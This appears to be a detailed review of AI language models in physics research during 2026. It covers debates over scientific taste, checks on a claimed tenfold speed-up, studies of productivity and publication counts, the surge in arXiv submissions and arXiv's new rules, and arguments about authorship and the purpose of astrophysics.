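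Their results also complicate both speakers' division of labour, in which people choose the problem and the machine solves it. The proposals agreed with the human papers much more often on the problem and the motivation than on the approach and the plan. A model can identify researchers' concerns from the literature, which makes that part of asking a question fairly easy. Finding an approach that will work is harder. Computing isn't physics, but theoretical physicists also rely most on judgement when they choose an approach, because they have to decide which approximations to trust.

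### Taste

Schwartz saw a different weakness in LLMs than Ginsberg did. Ginsberg thinks they won't produce unusual ideas, while Schwartz wrote in his essay for Anthropic that "LLMs are profoundly creative" but lack taste, by which he means a sense of which paths will be fruitful before they have followed them. On his view, a model can easily produce unusual ideas but can't tell which ones are good.

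AI-Mandel fits Schwartz's description better, since almost all its ideas were workable and people mainly chose among them. So does the experiment by Si and colleagues, in which the AI ideas looked more novel than the human ones until people tried them. The comparison by Chen and colleagues favours Ginsberg's view, because a system that keeps proposing to connect two bodies of work isn't profoundly creative in any ordinary sense. Both weaknesses seem to be real, and they make each other worse, because a narrow set of ideas is less likely to include a very good one and a poor judge is less likely to find it.

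Schwartz says that long experience has taught him to tell pretty quickly whether an idea is promising. He may well be right about his own field, but the experts in Si's study were not good at this. They preferred the AI ideas beforehand, and their early scores mostly had little relation to how the projects turned out. The AI ideas they first rated as more exciting even tended to be rated as less exciting once the projects were done. These experts were judging strangers' proposals, and a physicist choosing a project after years in one field knows much more. But nobody has measured how good physicists' taste is, so it is hard to say how far the models are from matching it.

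AI models can learn at least an imitation of scientific taste. Ordinary reinforcement learning needs a correct answer, and there isn't one for "which idea is better?" *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) used citations instead. It paired papers from the same field and period, one with many more citations than the other, to make about 720,000 pairs. Training rewarded a model for picking the more cited paper from the titles and abstracts. On physics papers, this raised its accuracy from 64.4% to 81.2%. It reached 83.3% on physics papers from 2025, which were too recent to be in the training data. GPT-5.4 got 77.4% on the first physics test without this training.

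The researchers then used the trained judge to teach another model to come up with ideas. For each starting paper, the second model proposed several follow-up ideas, and the judge compared every pair. Each idea's reward was the share of its comparisons that it won.

Tong and colleagues define taste by the total number of citations an idea can expect, which makes it a forecast of what the community will like. This is close to the opposite of what Ginsberg values. A model trained on citations should get better at finding fashionable topics, but an idea that most physicists reject may get few citations until an experiment supports it. Citation counts also include criticism as well as praise. Several papers cite Hsu's condition to explain why it fails.

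A better signal would be whether the idea worked. Egan's point about slow feedback applies here as much as to experiments, because it can take years to learn whether a physics question was worth asking, and each physicist pursues only a few dozen in a career. Human taste develops from the same sparse feedback, though, so a lack of data may slow the models without stopping them.

### What the panel agreed on

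In the panel discussion that ended the session, the four speakers seemed to agree about the human contribution. Chua reports that some called it "taste" and others "creativity" or "asking good questions", by which they seemed to mean questions that people find interesting. Their agreement was partly a matter of wording, since a person can be good at inventing questions and bad at choosing among them. But apparently nobody on the panel claimed that physicists would keep an advantage in calculation.

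Schwartz and Ginsberg also independently forecast that AI may learn to ask good questions within the next decade. This considerably weakens Ginsberg's reply. The reply still counters the claim that machines are already eating away at what physicists do best, but it no longer gives a reason to expect that physicists will keep that role. A student who started a six-year doctorate in autumn 2026 would graduate about four years before the decade ends.

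The forecast is also awkward for Schwartz, who expects models to surpass human intelligence within five years. If they take up to ten years to ask good questions, for some of that time they would be more intelligent than people but still unable to do what he considers the most important part of physics. He could mean that intelligence is mainly the ability to solve problems, but then surpassing human intelligence would matter less to physicists than his talk implied.

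The panel might still be partly right even if the forecast is correct. If a good question is one that people find interesting, people remain the final judges of it, however good the models become. But judging questions is a smaller job than asking them. Krenn's group already does this kind of judging when it reads through 184 designs and keeps seven, and a model that predicts what physicists will find interesting could do much of the sorting.

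Shane thinks knowledge of the field will still matter, because physicists can see past the hype and find "where the AI-shaped problem actually is". Chakraborty, the postdoc at Virginia Tech, says there must always be a person who is accountable, an argument that doesn't depend on who has the better ideas. He compares language models to Python and C++, which didn't put scientists out of work but became tools whose output scientists answer for. Journals and universities can insist on accountability whatever the models learn to do. Being accountable would take more work than the comparison suggests, because a physicist can usually trust Python to follow a program's instructions, whereas Schwartz had to check Claude's calculation step by step before he could take responsibility for it.

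## From March 2026: checking the tenfold figure

Schwartz estimated that his two weeks of work with Claude would have taken three to five months alone, or one to two years with a second-year student. Three months is about 13 weeks and five months about 22, so by his figures AI made him 6.5 to 11 times faster than working alone and 26 to 52 times faster than supervising a student. "Tenfold" is near the top of the range for working alone. In *AI and the practice of theoretical physics*, one of the more careful responses to the essay, Douglas Natelson took it as the comparison with a student, which understates Schwartz's claim.

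These ratios all use elapsed time. Schwartz also recorded 50 to 60 hours of supervision, but comparing hours of work would require assuming how many hours a week he would have spent on the project without AI.

| Assumed share of a 40-hour week | Hours needed without AI | Speed-up in hours of Schwartz's work |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 520–870 | 9–17 |
| Half | 260–430 | 4–9 |
| A quarter | 130–220 | 2–4 |

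A professor who teaches, supervises students and has other projects can rarely give one calculation a full week, so the lower rows may be more realistic.

The comparison with a student changes even more when it counts the supervisor's hours. A supervisor who meets a student for an hour a week spends 52 to 104 hours on the project over one to two years. Schwartz spent 50 to 60 hours working with Claude. He got his paper far sooner, but he may not have saved much of his own time.

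This was also a single project, which Schwartz chose because he was confident he could do it himself. A commenter on Natelson's blog asked how many problems Schwartz had tried before finding one that worked. Schwartz doesn't mention any others from December, but he wrote in March that he was trying ambitious problems, "most of which fail".

Failed attempts can cancel most of the speedup from AI. Suppose a calculation takes four months by hand or two weeks with AI, but half the attempts with AI fail and the physicist then has to do the work by hand. The average time is 2 + 0.5 × 17.3 = 10.7 weeks, only 1.6 times faster than working by hand. Schwartz probably lost less time to failures than this, since people often fail at ambitious problems without AI too.

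The biggest weakness of the tenfold figure is that nobody did the calculation the slow way. If Schwartz would have needed six weeks, the speed-up was only threefold. Even in fields where a fair comparison is easy to run, researchers often don't run one. During his doctorate in plasma physics, McGreivy wanted to use AI to solve the equations of fluids and plasmas faster. In *I got fooled by AI-for-science hype*, he describes how he and his adviser reviewed 76 papers in which researchers claimed to outperform a standard numerical method for fluids. In 60 of them, the researchers used a weak competing method or compared the methods on unequal terms, and every large speed-up came from such a comparison. Those papers were about specialised programs, not language models, but they show how much a speed-up can depend on the method chosen for comparison.

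### Natelson's objections

Natelson accepts that AI can speed up some kinds of work, but he notes that Schwartz is "not exactly unbiased", since the essay is on Anthropic's website and recommends paying for a $20 subscription. This is a good reason to be wary of the choice of example and the estimated number of months, but less of a reason to doubt the account of the calculation, because it describes so many of Claude's failures.

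He also complains that the essay doesn't discuss the tools' financial cost, energy use or environmental damage. The financial cost was probably small. According to the appendix to Schwartz's essay, Claude read about 27.5 million tokens and wrote 8.6 million. Even at an assumed price of $25 per million, that comes to about $900, much less than a professor's salary for three months. The energy use is harder to estimate because Schwartz gives no figure for running the model, and a full account would also include a share of the energy used to train it.

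Natelson's point about little-explored problems limits the claim more. One of his colleagues had tried these tools on such problems in higher dimensions and found them much less effective. Matthew Foster, another commenter, gave a possible reason. He wrote that most of the theoretical breakthroughs of the twentieth century, including the standard theory of superconductivity, came from solvable models that in effect have no dimensions or only one. It isn't clear that such models exist in higher dimensions, and if they don't, a language model would have few solved examples to learn from. The C-parameter calculation was much easier in this respect, because Schwartz and two colleagues had already published the method for two similar quantities.

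On the other hand, Schwartz's rules probably made the experiment slower than ordinary use. He could not edit a file or paste in his own work, even when that would have been quicker than explaining a mistake. He wrote that the tools had steadily improved by March, when he was using language models for all his research. He typically had four or five projects running at once and moved between them to check the output and send new prompts. Comparing one project with another leaves out the benefit of running several at once.

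People asked him why he wasn't publishing a paper every two weeks. He answered that he didn't see why he should, and that he expected physicists to spend the time saved on harder problems, aiming for "quality, not quantity". That is a reasonable way to use faster tools, but it means his paper count can't confirm or refute the tenfold claim.

### From one stage to the whole project

Even if AI does make some of the work ten times faster, a whole project usually gains much less. Suppose a project takes one unit of time and AI makes a share p of the work s times faster. That share now takes p/s, while the rest still takes 1 − p. The project as a whole is faster by a factor of

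1/((1 − p) + p/s).

Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law. If half the work becomes ten times faster, the project takes 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 of its original time, which makes it 1.8 times faster. In an experiment where people spend most of their time building and measuring, AI might help with only a fifth of the work. The project then takes 0.8 + 0.02 = 0.82 of the original time and is 1.2 times faster.

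| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Overall gain if that share is 10 times faster | Overall gain if that share takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.2 | 1.25 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 10 |
| 100% | 10 | no limit |

A reader of McGreivy's article, who works with physicists on a large project, wrote that people would work twice as fast if AI quickly did the most boring half of their tasks. Doubling their speed is the most they could gain, and it would require AI to do that half instantly.

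For a whole project to go ten times faster, AI must speed up at least 90% of the work, no matter how fast the AI is. This is conceivable in theoretical physics, where nearly all the work happens at a desk. But in Schwartz's project, Claude had a complete draft after three days, and Schwartz spent much of the remaining time finding and correcting its mistakes. A model that wrote the same draft instantly would have shortened the project from 14 days to 11, making it only 1.3 times faster. To gain much more, he would need a model that makes fewer mistakes or a quicker way to find them.

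The formula assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work, but they do more of whatever has become quicker. Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to allow for this (Kwa 2026) using a figure from Anthropic, whose contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. He assumed that coding had taken up half of their time before AI. If research needed code and other work in fixed proportions, the amount of code could at most have doubled. It rose eightfold, so the researchers must have found some use for the extra code. Kwa therefore used a standard economic model in which research output is the square root of the amount of code times the square root of the amount of everything else. Eight times the code then gives √8, or about 2.8, times the research.

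He lowered this to about 2.5, partly because AI probably speeds up unimportant code the most. The figure could be closer to 2 if AI uses more lines than a person would for the same task. Some of his colleagues disagree with the whole approach, but it shows how an eightfold increase in one product can mean only a twofold or threefold increase for the work as a whole.

AI companies also need computing power, much as experimenters need instruments, so their overall progress speeds up even less. Kwa quotes Anthropic's statement from April 2026 that AI's contribution was "well short of" doubling the pace of the company's progress. In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes.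 But in an interview that The News International reported on in November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build its successors) a major factor in the lab's recent gains. Both statements could be true if progress would have slowed without AI.

### Believed and measured speed-ups

Schwartz's estimate depends on his sense of how long the work would have taken without AI. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), a randomised trial by METR, tested how reliable such estimates are among programmers. The 16 developers in the trial had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. They listed 246 real tasks of about two hours each, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI for each one. When AI was allowed, most used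 a code editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

Tasks took the developers 19% longer with AI. Beforehand, they had expected AI to cut the time per task by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Among outside experts, economists had predicted a 39% reduction and machine-learning researchers 38%.

The developers thought they were working 1.25 times as fast as usual but were working 0.84 times as fast, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. The same error would reduce Schwartz's tenfold speedup to about 6.7, still a very large gain. But he was judging months of work, and the time that would take without AI is harder to estimate than the time for a two-hour task.

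The models have also improved since then. In a follow-up that began in August 2025, METR (2026) collected data on more than 800 tasks from 57 developers, ten of whom had been in the original trial. Those ten now took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

METR considers these results unreliable and probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30 to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20. The trial therefore lost the kind of task on which AI might give a tenfold speed-up. A similar trial with theoretical physicists could easily have the same problem, since Schwartz and others like him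 would have to give up AI for half their projects.

METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, including 129 academics and doctoral students. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the wording of the question. The gap makes sense because people use AI for things they wouldn't otherwise have bothered to do. A researcher might build an interactive data display in an hour instead of a week without bringing the project much closer to completion. Bernstein (2026) also estimated a threefold gain in *AI*, a blog post that enthusiastically recommended Schwartz's essay.

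Seven respondents answered ten or more to at least two of the questions about value, and METR looked at each case. It found public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. It was suspicious of two others and had too little information about another two. The seventh seemed to have AI agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, but METR thought this was better described as more output than as more valuable output. These cases don't refute Schwartz, who was talking about time, but they are a reason not to assume that a tenfold gain in speed means a tenfold gain in scientific value.

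The closest parallel to his experiment comes from climate science. *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (Buck, Caesar and colleagues, 2026) describes how 13 scientists used a system based on Google's Gemini to write a review of research on the Atlantic's overturning circulation, a system of ocean currents. They logged 46.5 hours in the system and estimated that such a task would normally take 100 to 200 hours, which implies a speed-up of 2.2 to 4.3 times. Yet when they estimated the speed-up directly, 38% of them put it at seven times or more. Again, nobody wrote the review without AI, so both figures rest on guesses about how long that would have taken.

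Less experienced researchers may gain less from the same tools. In *Can LLMs Produce Original Astronomy Research in a Semester?* (2026), graduate students who used language models for research in a class disagreed about whether the models saved them time. One found them a great help with the literature of an unfamiliar field, while another saved no time and learned mostly from reading the original papers. Unlike Schwartz, the students didn't have decades of experience to help them spot wrong answers.

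*Training for sustainable scientific software in the AI era* (2026) contrasts METR's original result with three field experiments on 4,867 professional developers, in which an AI coding assistant increased the number of completed tasks by about 26%. The paper cautions that neither result necessarily applies to particle physics.

Randomised experiments on scientists themselves are rarer. In early 2024, Wang, Liang and colleagues randomly selected about half of some 31,000 preprints and emailed their authors AI-generated comments (*Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale*, 2026). The comments increased revisions within a month by 12.55%, but revisions were so rare that this meant only one extra for every 200 papers. The effect was undetectable among authors with long careers. The experiment measured whether authors responded to feedback, so it can't show whether AI made their research faster.

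### Papers per author

Publication records cover far more people than any trial, though they measure output instead of time. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Science, December 2025), Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues analysed 2.1 million preprints from January 2018 to June 2024. They had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023, and used the differences in wording to detect later abstracts that a language model had probably helped to write. They counted an author as an adopter from the first such abstract onwards, then compared adopters' output before and after that date with that of similar non-adopters.

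On arXiv, adopters posted 36.2% more preprints after the change. The increase was 43.0% for authors with Asian names at Asian institutions and 23.7% for authors with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries. This gap suggests that much of the benefit came from help with writing in English. Models from that period were also much weaker at calculation than the one Schwartz used.

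Kusumegi and colleagues warn that they haven't shown that AI caused the increase. Their method of dating adoption is a particular problem, as Contaldi (2026) explains in *Is the arXiv Apocalypse upon us?*, citing a critique by Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet. If the detector wrongly flags 5% of abstracts, an author who posts one paper in a month has a 5% chance of being flagged, but one who posts five has a 23% chance. The method therefore tends to date adoption to a productive period, even for an author who never used AI. The critics found that it produced a positive effect even when they assigned adoption artificially, so 36% may well be too high.

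Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) studied a much longer period in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, which Nature published in January 2026. They searched 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in six natural sciences, including physics, and identified 310,957 that used AI. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers per year as those who didn't and received 4.84 times as many citations.

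The study doesn't show that AI triples a scientist's speed, because people who took up AI may already have been more ambitious or had better data and funding. The gap did remain when the researchers compared scientists with similar early careers. Most of the AI in the study was conventional machine learning, of the kind particle physicists use to sort collisions.

The same study found a drawback for science as a whole. Hao and colleagues converted each paper into a point in a 768-dimensional space, with papers on similar topics close together, and measured how wide an area a batch of papers covered. The AI papers covered 4.63% less than the others. They clustered where data were plentiful, while a topic's popularity or funding priority made almost no difference. If language models have the same effect, physicists could answer questions faster but study a narrower range of them.

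*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) is more favourable. It links AI use to greater novelty and more citations, though the benefits depended on how researchers used it. The two findings don't necessarily conflict, because each paper can combine ideas in a new way while the papers together concentrate on fewer topics.

### Physics preprints in 2026

AI agents like the one Schwartz used became widespread only after most of the data in these two studies ended, so neither study measures much of their effect. Contaldi, a cosmologist at Imperial College London, looked for that effect in arXiv's monthly counts. He compared January to September with the same months of the previous year, leaving out every paper also listed under computer science so that the boom in AI research wouldn't distort the results.

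| Field | Growth in 2025 | Growth in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Quantum physics | 13.3% | 33.6% |
| High-energy theory | 4.3% | 21.6% |
| Gravitation | 8.8% | 19.5% |
| Condensed matter | 9.2% | 17.1% |
| Astrophysics | 12.1% | 14.3% |
| High-energy experiment | 13.8% | 10.6% |

Growth in high-energy theory jumped in about December 2025, soon after the release of models that could work on their own for long periods. Growth in high-energy experiment slowed, even though the two groups share conferences and funding. *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (Nee, Zhong and Ni, 2026) found a similar contrast for January to August, with 20.3% growth in high-energy theory and 2.6% in nuclear experiment. This is roughly what the speed-up formula predicts if AI helps with most of a theorist's work and little of an experimenter's. However, high-energy experiment was about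 as far above its trend since 2022 as theory was above its own, although the trend for experiment was noisy and almost flat.

More physicists are also publishing alone. Single-author papers in condensed matter rose by 71%, while papers with several authors rose by 13%. High-energy experiment showed no shift towards single authorship.

For his paper, Contaldi had Claude Opus 5.5 collect the data, run the statistics and write the first draft. This took about 3.75 hours and some 60 interactions. He estimated that the work would otherwise have taken at least a working week, which implies another roughly tenfold speed-up. Again, nobody ran the comparison, and the figure covers only the work up to the first draft. The paper is dated five days after he asked the model his first question.

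The counts limit how common such gains can be, at least where they lead to more papers. If every theorist had become ten times faster and spent all the time saved writing papers, the number of high-energy theory papers would have grown by 900%, not 21.6%. Growth was about 17 percentage points higher than the year before, which could be explained by 2% of theorists each starting to post ten times as many papers, or by a small increase across the whole field. Contaldi counted individual authors in full only for mathematics, where the number of papers in September more than doubled in a year. Two-thirds of that growth came from more people posting papers, while the average number of papers per author that month rose only from 1.11 to 1.27.

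## Spring and summer 2026: more papers and too few referees

Language models have made papers much quicker to write but not much quicker to check, which causes trouble even if the models never produce a good idea. In Schwartz's project, the draft took three days, and correcting it took much of the next eleven days. An author who skips the corrections saves most of that time but leaves other people to check the preprint.

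### From a draft to an error in print

Cecilia Garraffo, who leads the AI group at the Center for Astrophysics in Cambridge, Massachusetts, began her career on theories of gravity that compete with Einstein's. She asked the best public versions of Claude and ChatGPT to solve the equations of one such theory for a rotating black hole. They "failed miserably", she told Sokol (2026) in *The Last Astronomers*, a feature for the journal Science. Claude still wrote an impressive-looking paper, and she realised only on reading it that it restated existing ideas in a complicated way. Many of the people who might have to judge such a paper lack her knowledge of the subject.

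The first people to check a paper are usually arXiv's moderators, volunteers who decide whether a submission is suitable to post but don't referee it. According to Data & Society, a research institute, they used to skim ten to fifteen abstracts a day. Good writing was a useful hint that the author was competent. Now a meaningless paper can have perfect grammar and plenty of citations, and moderators often have to read more carefully to spot it. A study of preprints by Kusumegi and colleagues also found that complex language had become an unreliable sign of a good paper.

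Meanwhile the moderators have far more to read.

| September | Submissions to arXiv | Average growth per year since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 9,869 | |
| 2024 | 20,569 | 10% |
| 2025 | about 26,000 | 26% |
| 2026 | 40,363 | 55% |

The 2025 figure comes from Data & Society and the others from Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, an announcement on arXiv's blog. She adds that the submissions of September 2026 led to almost 9,000 support tickets, or about one for every four or five papers. Computer science accounts for much of the growth. Submissions to arXiv's artificial intelligence category rose more than sixfold in two years, according to arXiv figures reported by 闻乐 (2026) in the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. Contaldi's counts show slower growth in physics, of 11 to 34% depending on the field, in the first nine months of 2026.

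Ethan Vishniac, editor-in-chief of the journals of the American Astronomical Society (AAS), told Sokol that submissions had surged since language models became popular and that referees were harder to find. The increase from established astronomers has mostly levelled off, but submissions from people outside the known community keep rising. Sokol gives no counts, so the size of the surge is unclear. This pattern would explain the shortage of referees, because editors can ask an established astronomer who submits an extra paper to referee one in return, while a paper from someone they don't know adds work without adding a referee they already trust.

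AAS editors have traditionally sent every author personal feedback. Vishniac said authors' replies are now sometimes so "weird" that he suspects he is corresponding with AI agents. "The quantity of things of low quality can strangle the system," he said, and the only solution he sees is "pretty much arbitrary gatekeeping".

An invented example shows how quickly errors can multiply. Suppose a journal receives 1,000 papers a year, 10% have a serious hidden error, and referees catch 60% of those, so 40 flawed papers get through. If submissions double, the share with errors also doubles because fewer authors check their work, and overworked referees catch only 40% of the flawed papers, then 240 get through, six times as many. The real numbers may be much better, but the three effects would still multiply.

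Correcting a published error takes even more work. Hsu's condition for nonlinear quantum mechanics got past the referees of *Physics Letters B*, and Oppenheim and Diósi each wrote a paper explaining what was wrong with it. Specialists will do that for a prominent claim by a well-known physicist, but they can't do it for thousands of obscure ones.

Referees would be short of time even if every extra paper were good. Alyssa Goodman, a colleague of Garraffo's, had been trying for years to separate the motion of a galaxy's spiral arms from other patterns in her data. She told Sokol that ChatGPT solved it in a few minutes, and her group planned several papers on the result.

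### False references

Language models can invent references with plausible titles and authors because they produce likely text. Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, tested 100 references and found that specialised search tools such as Elicit and Undermind almost never invent one, because they retrieve real papers and use ordinary code to verify each citation. These tools still make subtler mistakes, such as citing a real paper for a claim it doesn't support.

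Such mistakes are also harder to catch, because checking whether a paper supports a claim means reading it, while checking whether it exists takes seconds. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, regards false references mainly as a symptom of carelessness. He argued in an interview with Nature in May 2026 that authors who don't check that their references exist may well have skipped other checks. That inference is sensible for now, but it will become less useful as authors switch to tools that verify references automatically, because a careless author's references will then all exist even though the rest of the paper may be no better.

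Dietterich says the problem is worst in computer science, which accounts for about half of arXiv's papers. Finding the rate of false references in physics would require a separate count.

### What arXiv has tried

arXiv permits authors to use AI as a tool. Its restrictions concern unchecked output, unknown authors and sheer volume.

| In force from | Rule |
|---|---|
| 2024 | Nobody may have more than three active submissions at once |
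| Late 2025 | Review and position papers in computer science must pass peer review first |
| 21 January 2026 | First-time authors need an endorsement from an established author in their field |
| May 2026 | Authors who submit unchecked AI output risk a one-year ban |
| 1 October 2026 | Nobody may submit more than two papers a month, including rejected ones |

The Decoder reported that arXiv might extend the rule on review papers to other fields if they had similar problems. The endorsement rule already affects physicists. Before January, an email address at a reputable institution was enough for endorsement, according to Library Learning Space (2026). Ralph Wijers, the Amsterdam astronomer who chairs arXiv's editorial council, said the change was meant to reduce fraudulent submissions.

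The ban requires "incontrovertible evidence" that the authors didn't check what a model wrote. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, gave CERN Courier (2026) examples such as citations of papers that don't exist, or a leftover instruction from the model to fill in the real numbers from an experiment. A wrong derivation with real references would probably not qualify, since people also make mistakes in derivations.

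Dietterich said that authors returning from a ban could post only papers that a reputable peer-reviewed venue had already accepted. Sigurðsson described the requirement more mildly in July, as one that arXiv imposes in some cases and typically lifts after three such papers.

Each author is responsible for the whole paper "irrespective of how the contents were generated", according to the announcement quoted by FlowingData (2026). A Physics World columnist warned physicists that a lapse could therefore get all their co-authors banned as well. arXiv makes an exception for experiments with thousands of authors. It would ask the collaboration to find and punish whoever posted the paper without clearance, and might also suspend that person. Sigurðsson said outsiders had listed collaborations as authors without telling them.

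Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) reported that research-integrity experts welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv could enforce it on so many papers. Sigurðsson sees a similar difficulty with software for detecting AI text, because arXiv has to test and install each tool, and it soon becomes useless as models improve and authors adapt. Natalie Khalil, whose company sells AI help with peer review, objected that banned researchers would publish elsewhere. Dietterich replied that this was no reason for arXiv to host their work.

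The October cap directly limits submissions. Boboris calls it a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation and works out a reasonable publication rate for authors with AI. Rejected papers count toward the cap because moderators have to look at them too. arXiv also wants fewer "salami papers", in which authors slice one study into several.

Submissions still rose by another 4% in the cap's first month, to a record 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). One month is too short to judge the cap, especially since nobody knows how many papers would have arrived without it. But there is good reason to expect little effect, because most of the growth Contaldi found in mathematics came from more people posting papers, and a limit of two per person barely affects such growth.

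Brian Nosek, who directs the Center for Open Science, told Nature he had informal evidence that a small number of people produce much of the AI slop. Even if he is right, the cap may not lower total submissions much, because those people may account for only a small share of them. The cosmologist Peter Coles, who blogs as telescoper (2026), pointed out that the cap applies only to the person who submits a paper, so members of a large collaboration can easily get around it by taking turns.

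### Authorship and journal rules

arXiv's policy on authorship led Schwartz to remove Claude from the author list of his C-parameter paper. David Hogg, an astrophysicist at New York University, defends that kind of rule in an essay he posted in February. An author, argues Hogg (2026), in *Why do we do astrophysics?*, must be able to take responsibility for the work and explain later why they did it that way. A model can produce an explanation, but only by working backwards from the paper, because it doesn't remember writing it. Two bodies that advise journals, the Committee on Publication Ethics and the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, have a more legal version of the argument, which is that a model can't sign a copyright agreement.

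An agent that keeps complete notes could answer many questions about its work, so the argument about memory may not last. The argument about responsibility is stronger, because a physicist who publishes nonsense can lose their reputation or job, and Claude has neither.

Rachel Burley, the APS's chief publications officer, took a similar position at the summit's town hall on AI. According to APS News, she thought the tools could make researchers, editors and reviewers more efficient, but insisted on "having a human in the loop" and on scientific rigour behind anything AI produces. This leaves open which human she meant. An author who doesn't read the draft carefully doesn't provide a safeguard, and journals are short of careful referees.

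In April a 20-year-old in Chennai, India, wrote in a blog post that his own software had conceived, carried out and written a study of a distant radio source. By his account, which Sokol summarises, an AAS journal accepted the paper in March and later rejected it because he hadn't disclosed how he had used AI. The reason he gives doesn't involve an error in the paper. Disclosure helps readers judge how much checking a result may need, but somebody still has to check it. A penalty for hiding AI use also works only if authors who disclose it can expect a fair hearing, because otherwise they have a reason to hide it.

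### Who gains from cheap writing

AI most clearly benefits physicists who write in a second language. In the study by Kusumegi and colleagues, output rose most among authors at Asian institutions, plausibly because AI helped them with English. Reviewers may have underrated these authors' earlier papers by mistaking awkward English for poor science.

Some native speakers dislike losing that advantage. In *The machines are fine. I'm worried about us*, Minas Karamanis (2026), a cosmologist at Berkeley, recalls a successful colleague who became agitated when Karamanis suggested that the models might help non-native speakers. By Karamanis's account, the colleague feared losing his edge as a fluent writer. He now champions AI agents for research.

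People far from rich departments also gain help with code and literature, though Garraffo's colleagues worried about making science depend on subscriptions to some of the world's wealthiest companies. The measures against slop could cancel part of this gain. A capable beginner with no contacts may struggle to get the arXiv endorsement that a Harvard student can ask for down the corridor. Vishniac's "arbitrary gatekeeping" would also hurt people without contacts most.

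Models may eventually reduce the referees' workload too, since by autumn 2026 they were finding errors in published work. But a journal would still need someone to decide which of the reported errors are real.

### What astrophysics is for

Some astronomers fear that the flood of papers could end their field as a human activity. Hogg began his essay after a guest talk at his department in September 2025. As the speaker talked, an AI system called Denario generated whole research projects on the screen behind him, some of them obviously silly. The speaker told the audience, mostly graduate students, that nobody needed graduate students any more. One of them, Matthew Daunt, said "I'm not cattle" when he met Hogg straight after the talk.

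Hogg considers two extreme policies. Under "ban-and-punish", astronomers would outlaw language models for all but menial tasks. He rejects this policy because it would violate academic freedom and start an arms race between the models and the software that detects their writing. Sigurðsson's experience at arXiv suggests Hogg was right about the arms race.

Under "let-them-cook", models would do research without restriction, which Hogg expects to lead to the death of astrophysics. He estimates that a model can complete a project about 10⁵ times as fast as a capable human team, and that American astronomers have enough computing capacity to run about 10⁴ copies. Together, the copies could write papers at 10⁹ times the rate of one person. Astronomers, who have a duty to verify and cite relevant work, could never keep up.

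The speed estimate is generous. A month has about 43,000 minutes, so a factor of 10⁵ means doing more than two months' work in one minute. Doing three months' work in an hour, which is closer to what the Denario speaker promised, gives a factor of about 2,000. The conclusion hardly depends on the exact speed, because people couldn't read a literature even 100 times its present size. Hogg himself raises a better objection, that there may not be a billion good ideas a year. He answers that the models would still do nearly all the research that the available ideas allow.

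His argument also assumes that astrophysics is roughly equivalent to its literature. *Astrophysics in the Era of Artificial Intelligence powered by Large Language Models*, a reply from September 2026, attributes many of the alarming scenarios to that assumption and predicts that the disruption will be very beneficial. Astronomers could also relax the duty to follow everything relevant and read only what someone they trust has vouched for. That would save them time, but it would again disadvantage unknown authors.

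The arithmetic rests on the view that astrophysics has no "clinical value", as Hogg puts it, meaning that its results don't cure or feed anyone. On this view, faster answers are worth less than the people who learn by looking for them, and a supervisor should give a student a project because the student will benefit from it. The argument would be much weaker for a branch of physics that leads to better batteries or medical scanners.

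Garraffo disagrees about the value of the answers. She loves "to chase the truth", and she told Sokol that hiding it so that people could feel they had discovered it would be "very narcissistic, in a way". Yet her ideal is a model that solves hard equations while people choose the questions and interpret the results. Beyond that level, she said, "we have to press the brakes". Her deputy, Rafael Martínez-Galarza, is closer to Hogg's view. He would rather spend months on a problem with another person than minutes with a chatbot, although he uses Claude and feels the pressure to produce more.

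That pressure comes partly from the way astronomers judge each other. Natalie Hogg, a cosmologist at Cambridge, wrote in a February essay that language models force the field to admit that "we do not do well at assessing ourselves and our peers". Hiring committees count papers and citations because the quality of recent work is hard to judge. Unless someone reads both, a paper that takes an afternoon counts as much as one that takes a year. arXiv's rules don't change what hiring committees reward. Hogg's essay also describes how she went from outspoken sceptic to daily user, and Karamanis was struck by her fear that she wouldn't check the output carefully enough.

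David Hogg is looking for a middle way but admits he may not find one. He likes two rules of thumb from colleagues. One is to ask a model only for the kind of help you would ask of a colleague who isn't a co-author, such as finding a paper or speeding up some code. The other is never to give readers something that took much less time to write than to read. Schwartz's paper follows the second rule, since he spent 50 to 60 hours supervising it, but it clearly breaks the first, because Claude did the calculations and wrote the text.

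Hogg is firmer about disclosure. He suggests that astronomers might have to publish every exchange they have with a model during a project, because it can answer the same prompt differently each time. For the C-parameter calculation, that would mean publishing 51,248 messages, more than any referee has time to read.

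## August to November 2026: AI solves unpublished research problems

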